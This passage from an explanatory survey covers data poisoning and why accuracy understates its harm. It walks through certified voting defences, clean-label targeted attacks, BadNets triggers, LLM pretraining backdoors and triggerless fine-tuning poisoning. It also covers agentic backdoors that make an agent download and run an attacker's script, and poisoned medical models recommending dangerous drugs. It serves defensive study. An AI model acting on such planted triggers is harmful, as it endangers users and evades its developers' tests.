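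To get the tightest limit, Steinhardt and colleagues look for the $\theta$ with the smallest $U$. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the worst point for the current model and then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The points it finds also make up an attack, so the researchers can compare the limit with the damage an attacker could actually do.

In the sensor example from the previous section, there are nine clean readings of 0, and the attacker adds one reading between 0 and 1. For small $\theta$, $U(\theta) = \theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2/9$, which is smallest at $\theta = 0.1$, where it equals 0.1. This limit holds, but it is ten times the actual error on the clean readings after the worst attack, which is 0.01, because it includes the loss on the planted reading. In the experiments on images, the trained model usually fitted the planted points almost perfectly, so the limit was close to the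 real damage.

The experiments used support vector machines on four datasets. The table covers three of them: MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s), Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) and IMDB (film reviews classified as positive or negative). It omits the fourth, the Enron spam data. In the first three rows, the filters use the true centroids, which a real defender would not know. In the last two, they estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. The table gives the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data.

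| Data | Centroids | Poison | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

For the first two rows the computed upper limits were 7% and 10%, so no attack could have done much more damage, as long as the approximations hold. The 1s and 7s are far apart, and a planted image that passes the filters cannot be very misleading. The same filters gave the film reviews little protection. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful review that is no further from the centroid than a real one.

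The last two rows are more worrying, because real filters have to estimate what is normal from the same data they are filtering. The attacker's points shift the centroids and tilt the slab until points that the original filter would have rejected can pass. But Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that both image datasets were safe with up to 5% poison.

Their limit assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not discard clean examples that matter. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. Because the calculation needs the clean data, they present it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

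Even where the bound holds, it limits only the average loss. That loss is at least 1 for every wrong prediction, so the bound also limits the error rate. Limiting the damage to utility takes a further step, such as an inequality relating prediction error to decision loss. Without that step, a model with a 4% error rate could be wrong on the 4% of cases where mistakes do the most harm.

### Attackers who expect a filter

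Defenders often judge a filter by trying it against known attacks. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, show how misleading this can be. They tested five common kinds of filter. Two were the sphere and slab filters, which used estimated centroids. The others discarded points that a first model fitted badly, points far from their nearest neighbours, or points that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data. These filters defeated all the existing attacks tried, none of which had been designed to evade them.

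Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past such filters. Their first idea was to cluster the poisoned points. A filter based on the distance to a point's five nearest neighbours will keep a strange point if the attacker has put several more beside it. Clustering need not weaken the attack. For a support vector machine with two classes, they prove that an attacker facing a fixed filter of a suitable shape needs only two distinct points, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary.

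Their second idea was to treat the filter as a constraint in the attacker's optimization problem, so every planted point has to pass it. The constraint makes an already difficult bilevel problem harder. In one of their shortcuts, the attacker first chooses a model that fits the training data well but makes many mistakes on new data, then looks for permitted points that will lead the learner to it.

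With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews, despite the filters. The attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, although Koh and colleagues report that the attacks were still strong when the attacker didn't know the test set. Filtering still stops careless attackers, but these results show that a filter's performance against old attacks is poor evidence of how it will do against a new one.

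### Certification by voting

A different approach limits how much of the system any one example can affect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into $k$ separate parts and train a model on each. The models then vote on how to classify each new input. A planted example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose a spam filter consists of 51 models, and 36 of them classify an email as legitimate while 15 call it spam. In the worst case, one planted example takes a vote from the winning side and gives it to the other, which narrows the gap by two. After ten planted examples the vote could be 26 to 25, and the email still gets through. It takes an eleventh to reverse the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is safe against

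$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or deleted examples, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. This number is a certificate for that one email. It holds however clever the attacker is, and the defender can compute it from data that may already contain poison. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may belong in a different part.

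The split must also be tamper-proof. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by a rule that depends only on that image, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an attacker can't move other people's images to different parts by adding their own.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images with the labels removed, and each needs only a few labels from its own part of the data. The certificates are then much larger. The table shows how many changes Levine and Feizi could certify for at least half of the test images.

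| Data | Added or deleted images | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

Nine images are about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack by Lu and colleagues used poison equal to 3% of the set and lowered a network's accuracy by about five and a half points. Between 0.02% and 3%, nobody has either a guarantee or a very damaging attack on overall accuracy.

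With more parts, the attacker must change more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that this trade-off is unavoidable. They conjecture that if the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input reliably, no defence with $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ bad ones, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 examples and a task that takes 1,000 to learn, the limit would be around 50, roughly because a random selection of 1,000 examples would then contain one bad example on average. They proved the conjecture for several simple problems. If it is true in general, voting is close to the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to use models that learn from less data. By adding altered copies of the images to the training data, they doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10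 and tripled them on traffic signs without losing accuracy.

This is a problem for anyone with little data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to models that classify the points of a network, where both the labels and the links may be poisoned. The data are so scarce that they can in practice be split into at most about ten parts, and hardly any predictions are certified against even one bad label or link. A wildlife park with a few hundred records of snares would presumably have the same problem.

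A certificate's value to a decision maker depends on how they use the label. If a mail program delivers or blocks an email based only on its label, and planted examples cannot change that label, they do the user no harm on that email. A patrol plan uses predictions for every valley, so if only half the valleys have certificates, an attacker can still target the others. A certified label can also be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that planted examples cannot change it.

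### Recent certificates

Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that one bad example can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then use those numbers to find the fewest label changes an attacker would need to reverse the overall vote. If each of the 36 models in the spam example could withstand three changed labels, the attacker would need 44 changes instead of 11.

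This greatly reduces the need to split the data. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for a thousand parts. A single model trained on all the data still had useful certified accuracy (the share of test images that it classifies correctly and whose classification the attacker cannot change) with up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi could not certify any image beyond 500. These are among the strongest results so far, but they apply only to changed labels, and the main ones are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For real networks, they are approximations that improve with width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still regard voting as the best certified defence against attackers who can also change the examples.

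Language models are harder to certify because they produce long text, and one changed word can alter everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that planted data cannot change the output. Validity means that planted data cannot produce an output that the defender has listed as harmful. Validity is often easier to certify because many different openings may all be harmless, and an attacker who wants a particular phrase has to win enough votes for it.

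One test of validity used a system that chooses which software tool to call, such as one that transfers money. The system had 500 copies of a small language model, each adapted to a different part of a set of 50,000 training examples, and the copies voted on which tool to call. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the total, to make the system call a different tool. That is almost the highest number that 500 votes can certify. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running all 500 copies one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single model, although with enough processors they could run at the same time.

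Voting may protect against much larger attacks than its certificates cover. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against a vote of 20. Certificates for 20 models can cover only far smaller amounts of poison, so this result is evidence about one attack, not a guarantee.

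Of these guarantees, validity comes closest to a limit on lost utility, because the defender decides which outputs count as harmful. A bank could list every transfer to an unapproved account as harmful and certify that a given number of planted examples cannot cause one. But it would still have to show that the outputs missing from the list would lose it little money, and a transfer of the wrong amount to an approved account could lose just as much as a listed one.

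## Attacks that overall accuracy does not reveal

An attacker often needs only a few particular mistakes. Suppose a mail filter is 98% accurate, and an attacker poisons it so that it fails on every email containing a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1 of every 10,000 emails, and the filter treats all other mail as before. Write $q$ for the share of inputs that the attack affects, $a$ for the filter's accuracy on those inputs before the attack, and $s$ for the share of them it now gets wrong. Its overall accuracy falls by

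$$q \, \bigl(a - (1 - s)\bigr) \leq q$$

So even if the filter used to get all of these emails right and now gets all of them wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points.

An ordinary test would not show a change of that size. If the filter's makers measure its accuracy on 10,000 random emails, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.14 percentage points, 14 times the effect of the attack. The sample would contain about one email with the phrase, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. This problem exists regardless of what decisions depend on the filter.

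### One chosen input

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one chosen input wrong. The focused attack on SpamBayes was an early example. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked neural networks this way using training images with correct labels. One of their poisoned images looks like an ordinary dog, and anyone checking the data would label it as one. Inside the network, its representation is very close to that of a particular fish photograph. A network trained to classify the first image as a dog will then tend to classify the fish as a dog too. The attacker doesn't need access to the labelling process and could leave such images on the web for someone to collect.

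Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that had already learned to recognise many kinds of object, using about 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different target photograph, and the network always misclassified the target. Its overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points, and by 0.4 at most. The average drop is about two of the 1,099 test photographs, one of which was presumably the target.

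The perfect success rate depended largely on this set-up. The last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When the researchers retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended the method to networks that the attacker cannot inspect.

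### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker can add the trigger to any input, so they don't have to pick the input before training, as they do with targeted poisoning.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer tests the network on private data and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a set threshold. A dishonest trainer therefore wants a network that passes this test but misbehaves when the input contains the trigger. This trainer controls the whole training process, which most poisoners do not, but Gu and colleagues relied mainly on adding mislabelled images to the training data.

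In one experiment, the network had to recognise American traffic signs, and the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker's goal was to make the network classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

| Sticker | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
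| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower backdoor scored slightly higher than the clean network, so it would pass any accuracy threshold that the clean network passes. Separate scores for each type of sign would have revealed a little more. With the yellow square backdoor, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. But the customer has no clean network to compare these scores with.

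The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network to Swedish signs using clean data. The adapted network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor, but it fell to 61.6% on signs with the sticker.

### Two measures and what they leave out

Researchers who study backdoors usually report the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of chosen or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), still distinguishes backdoors from cruder poisoning because they cause targeted misbehaviour without changing clean accuracy.

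This pair of measures reveals attacks that overall accuracy misses, but it doesn't show how much harm they do. For that, a defender also needs to know how often the trigger occurs and what each failure costs. If a system handles $N$ inputs, a share $q$ of them contain the trigger, the attack succeeds on a share $s$ of those, and each success costs $c$ on average, the expected loss is

$$N \, q \, s \, c$$

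The attack success rate measures only $s$. A bank's payment system that handles a million requests a month could have two backdoors. The trigger for the first occurs in 1 of every 10,000 requests, and the attack works 90% of the time and costs the bank £1 per success, so the expected loss is £90 a month. The trigger for the second occurs once a month and the attack works only 10% of the time, but each success costs £100,000, so the expected loss is £10,000 a month. The backdoor with the lower success rate causes over a hundred times the expected loss, and neither would noticeably change the system's accuracy.

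The frequency $q$ is also hard to estimate from past data, because an attacker may control it. A sticker on one stop sign affects every car that passes, and the attacker can put up more stickers.

### Poisoned pretraining

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the public web. Developers then train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing the pretraining data.

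Earlier work assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could hope to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison for a bigger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest, all smaller models, on half or double that amount.

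The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

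Even a tiny share of bad data is enough to make a model produce gibberish after one rare phrase, because that gibberish adds almost nothing to overall error. This is consistent with the limit that Kearns and Li proved, which relates the share of bad examples to the overall error that a learner can guarantee.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training an existing model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They reported clean accuracy, attack success rate and near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. In another, they taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the number of clean examples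 rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that developers give their models, and they studied only a narrow range of behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that getting any particular document into the training data is a greater difficulty for attackers than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

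### Poison without a trigger phrase

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of instructions and good responses. Many datasets of such examples come from public repositories. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri et al., 2026) studies an attacker who adds a few examples to such a dataset so that the model misbehaves on one type of task, such as writing poems. The attacker doesn't need a trigger phrase, because the request for a poem itself triggers the misbehavior.

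Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attacker wanted the models' poems to mention something specific, such as a particular year or any country in Central America. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time, although the average success rate over all versions and models was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks, the planted words appeared in only about 0.5% of responses, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one point.

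The attack was less effective on two other writing tasks, where it succeeded 22% and 12% of the time on average. It also depended heavily on the method of fine-tuning. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% when the researchers updated all the model's weights. They suggest that updating all the weights dilutes the effect of the poisoned data. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for those models, so the weights changed less at each step, which may explain some of the difference.

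Accuracy is a particularly poor guide to the harm from an attack that makes a model mention 1997 in its poems. Mentioning the year is not an error, so a tester could read every affected poem and find nothing to count. The harm depends on what the attacker makes the model mention. A year in a poem is harmless, but a company could use the same method to get its product into shopping advice, which would cost some customers money.

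*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is even harder to see. It gives a model a general fondness for a subject such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The poisoned examples are short answers to everyday questions, written by another model with that preference, and the researchers removed any that referred to the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. When the researchers also removed a random tenth of the data before training OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it named Catholicism in 64% of its answers when asked in various ways for its favourite religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named Catholicism.

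None of the 11 defences that work on the training data stopped the attack in every case. A language model given a full description of the attack, including the subject it promoted, flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. After that filter, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism 66% of the time. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced this to 44%. The most successful defence was a classifier trained on poisoned examples from the attack, which no real defender would have. In tests on a smaller model, it completely stopped the attack that promoted Stalin, but not the other three.

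In most of these experiments, all of the fine-tuning data were poisoned, so the attacker would have to supply the entire dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. One possible reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them barely changes how the model responds to it, whereas every clean answer may weaken a general preference. If so, a defender can weaken some kinds of poisoning by adding clean data, but not others.

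Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering the data. A language model acting as judge flagged something odd in all the direct interviews with models that had a simple pro-Reagan preference, but also in 30% of interviews with an unpoisoned model. Interviews were much less effective when the researchers made the preference conditional, so that the model favored Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned.

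### When the model acts

Gibberish and unwanted opinions are only text, but an agent can also take actions, because it is a language model connected to tools that carry out what it writes, for instance by running its commands. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents in three further training stages, using only clean data: examples of good responses, human preferences about safety (which an attacker could also poison), and practice on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

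This backdoor survived the clean training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. The researchers compared two triggers. One was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without help from the attacker. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The agent responded to each request 32 times. The results for the largest model were as follows.

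| Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Both columns are attack success rates, and for the rare string they differ by a factor of almost six. Hu and colleagues emphasise the higher figures because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but it assumes the trigger is common. The higher figures also hide some of the variation between requests. If every try with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would produce at least one success in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests.

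The comparison between the triggers is also imperfect because they were tested on different kinds of tasks. The file-path tests used requests to set up a machine, where downloading a script can be a natural step, while the rare-string tests excluded any task that involved downloads. The unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command in either test.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses.

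Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, though the middle model's results ranged from 24% to 84% across training runs. The main poisoning rate of 0.1% would be about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the earlier study. In a single run with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string succeeded on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries. So it remains unclear whether a few hundred documents could plant a harmful action that survives an agent's later training.

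Researchers measuring the attack also can't know how much harm a success would do, because the attacker can rewrite the script on their server at any time. The same command might do nothing one day and delete the user's files the next. Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs and requiring a person's approval for risky ones. These steps can prevent the harm even if nobody finds the trigger.

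The problem of measuring harm is easier to see in medical advice, where the consequences of different actions are familiar. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on either clean or poisoned answers about real patients' notes. They counted how often each version gave certain recommendations for other patients.

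| Recommendation | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous combination of drugs | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The poisoned models scored almost as well as the clean ones on three standard sets of medical questions. Across nine comparisons, the poisoned models scored about 1.4 points lower on average, and in three they scored higher. The largest drop was 6.5 points, on one question set for the model that recommended dangerous drugs, and a careful tester might have investigated it. These models were trained only on poisoned answers, which is an extreme case. Models trained with a smaller share of poisoned answers gave fewer harmful recommendations.

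Yang and colleagues calculate an attack success rate for each task and then average the rates across tasks. This average gives equal weight to an unnecessary ultrasound, which wastes money and an hour of the patient's time, and a dangerous combination of drugs, which could kill the patient. An attacker who stopped causing unnecessary ultrasounds and concentrated on dangerous drug combinations could kill more patients even as the average success rate fell.

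## When a prediction error costs something and when it does not

Accuracy, like an average attack success rate, gives every error the same weight, so it measures utility only for someone for whom all errors are equally bad.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them malicious. Filter A lets through 60 of the malicious messages and blocks no legitimate ones. Filter B lets through only 10 malicious messages but blocks 190 legitimate ones. The table gives the total cost of each filter's errors, assuming a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs either 1 or 100.

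| Filter | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 99.4% | 60 | 6,000 |
| B | 10 | 190 | 98.0% | 200 | 1,190 |

If all errors cost the same, A is the better filter. B is better if a miss costs more than 3.8 times as much as a false alarm. If each miss costs 100, an attacker who poisoned the training data so that the company ended up with A instead of B would raise the filter's accuracy by 1.4 points but cost the company an extra 4,810.

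Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write the relationship as an equation. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. If $R(c)$ is the average cost per message, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 2R(1/2)$$

For filter A, $R(1/2)$ is 0.003, which gives an accuracy of 0.994. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore the same as ranking them by $R(c)$ with $c$ set to one half. Flores and colleagues doubt that this suits many real decisions. In screening for prostate cancer, a missed tumour can kill the patient, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and accuracy counts these errors equally. They also used a language model to check how 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 evaluated classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at two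 of the three, with a share of over 50%.

### Scoring probabilities

Many filters output a probability, and the user decides how high it must be before the filter blocks a message. If a message has probability $p$ of being malicious, the expected loss is $(1-p)c$ from blocking it and $p(1-c)$ from delivering it. Blocking has the lower expected loss when $p$ is greater than $c$. For the company that loses 100 from a miss and 1 from a false alarm, $c$ is 1/101, so it should block any message with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious.

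At this company, an attack that lowers a malicious message's probability from 5% to 0.5% gets the message delivered. But if the filter's makers compute accuracy with a threshold of 50%, they count the message as a miss both before and after the attack, so their accuracy figure does not change. If the attack lowers another malicious message's probability from 90% to 40%, they record a new error, but the company still blocks the message and loses nothing.

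Makers of a filter who don't know their users' thresholds can still evaluate its probabilities with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty once the truth is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is proper. The absolute difference is not, because a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain would do best to report 0.

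Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected these rules to decisions. Apart from some degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses of people who face two-option decisions with different thresholds. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the penalty for a forecast $x$ as

$$g_1(x) = \int_x^1 (1-q)\, m(q)\, dq \qquad g_0(x) = \int_0^x q\, m(q)\, dq$$

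where $g_1$ applies if the event happens and $g_0$ if it does not. The variable $q$ is a person's threshold. The weight $m(q)$ combines how likely decisions with that threshold are and how much is at stake in them.

Suppose a filter gives a malicious message a 30% probability of being malicious. Everyone whose threshold $q$ is above 0.3 lets it through and loses $1-q$. If every threshold has a weight of 2, the total penalty is $2\int_{0.3}^{1}(1-q)\,dq = 0.49$. This equals the Brier penalty, $(1-0.3)^2$, so the Brier score suits someone who considers all thresholds equally important.

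The logarithmic score, $-\ln x$ if the event happens, comes from the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, which is largest near 0 and 1. It therefore reacts more strongly than the Brier score to the attack that lowers a probability from 5% to 0.5%. The logarithmic penalty rises from 3.0 to 5.3, while the Brier penalty rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Accuracy is the limiting case in which all the weight is on a threshold of one half. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) suggest choosing a rule whose weight is concentrated around the threshold that matters. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, when users know their costs only roughly.

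An attack that harms only the people at one threshold can still leave a good average. Levinstein also assumes that the decision does not affect the predicted event. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but less so for a park warden whose patrols influence where poachers go.

### Large errors that do no harm

A filter can handle each message separately, but some decisions depend on several predictions at once. Suppose a driver must choose between a motorway, which will take 10 minutes, and a coast road, which will take 12. The driver doesn't know these times and takes whichever road a model predicts will be quicker. The table compares two pairs of predictions.

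| Predicted time, motorway | Predicted time, coast road | Average squared error | Driver takes | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 44.5 | Motorway | 0 |
| 11.1 | 10.9 | 1.21 | Coast road | 2 |

Predictions of 5 and 20 minutes are far off, but they rank the roads correctly, so the driver loses no time. The driver loses two minutes with predictions of 11.1 and 10.9, which are much closer to the truth but rank the roads in the wrong order.

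To write this generally, let $c$ be the list of true costs and $\hat{c}$ the list of predicted ones. A decision $x$ is a list of numbers that records how much of each option the decision maker uses. Here it is (1, 0) for the motorway and (0, 1) for the coast road, and its cost is $c \cdot x$. If $x^*(c)$ is the cheapest decision for costs $c$, the decision loss is

$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c \cdot x^*(\hat{c}) - c \cdot x^*(c)$$

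In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) introduced this measure as a loss function for training models and showed that in one simple special case it counts classification errors. If the two roads' times always differed by exactly one minute, for example, every wrong choice would add one minute to the trip, and the average decision loss in minutes would equal the share of wrong choices.

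An attacker who wanted to maximize squared error could raise the predicted time for the coast road without limit, and the driver would still take the motorway. To do any harm, the attacker has to reverse the two-minute gap between the predictions. The smallest squared error that achieves this comes from raising the motorway's predicted time and lowering the coast road's, each by just over a minute. A defender watching for large errors would notice the first attack but might miss the second.

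In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) use the example of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. Overestimating the value of an item that belongs in the knapsack, or underestimating the value of one that doesn't, increases the prediction error without changing the choice. They note that, beyond a certain point, reducing prediction errors may not reduce decision loss and can increase it.

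Errors are more often harmful when the prediction itself is the decision. A doctor who gives exactly the warfarin dose a model predicts passes every error on to the patient. If the harm grew with the square of the dose error, squared error would be the right measure of decision loss.

### What small errors guarantee

Although large errors may do no harm, small ones guarantee a small decision loss when costs are linear, as they are for the driver. Write $\hat{x}$ for the decision the driver makes and $x^*$ for the best one. Then

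$$
\begin{aligned}
c\cdot\hat{x} - c\cdot x^* &= (c-\hat{c})\cdot\hat{x} + (\hat{c}\cdot\hat{x} - \hat{c}\cdot x^*) + (\hat{c}-c)\cdot x^* \\
&\le (c-\hat{c})\cdot\hat{x} + (\hat{c}-c)\cdot x^* \\
&\le 2\max_{x}\, |(\hat{c}-c)\cdot x|
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds and subtracts the predicted costs. The second line drops the middle bracket, which can't be positive because $\hat{x}$ has the lowest predicted cost. The remaining terms are the amount by which the model underestimates the cost of the chosen route and the amount by which it overestimates the cost of the best one. Neither can be more than the largest error for any route.

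With predictions of 11.1 and 10.9, the largest error is 1.1, so the limit is twice that, 2.2, just above the actual loss of 2. With predictions of 5 and 20, the limit is 16, but the actual loss is 0.

The limit becomes weaker as decisions combine more predictions. If a route has 20 stretches of road and each prediction is off by up to half a minute, the error for the whole route could be as much as 10 minutes, and the decision loss could be as much as 20 minutes.

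There is also a version for averages. If $B$ is the greatest length $\lVert x \rVert$ of any permitted decision, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{c},c)] \le 2B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{c}-c\rVert^2}$$

A defender who could certify a limit on average squared error would therefore also have a limit on average decision loss. Turning a guarantee about predictions, like the one from Steinhardt and colleagues, into one about utility requires this kind of inequality. However, because of the square root, a hundredfold reduction in squared error lowers the limit on decision loss only tenfold.

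For a classifier, the total cost is at most the number of errors times the cost of the most expensive one. This limit equals the actual cost of filter A's errors, £6,000, but for filter B it is £20,000, when the errors cost only £1,190. If a single error could cost £100,000, the limit would be of little use unless the model made almost no errors.

Accuracy is therefore a good enough measure when errors are very small or all do about the same harm. A tester can also measure it without knowing what anyone stands to lose, and the same predicted travel times can serve both a commuter and an ambulance service. But these limits assume that the decision doesn't change the true costs. An opponent who sees the decision and responds to it can change them, so the limits are less reliable for a patrol plan than for a driver's route.

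### Training a model for the decision

A two-stage learner first fits a model for accuracy, then uses its predictions to make a decision. Perfect predictions would lead to perfect decisions, but real models make errors, and how a model is trained affects where those errors occur.

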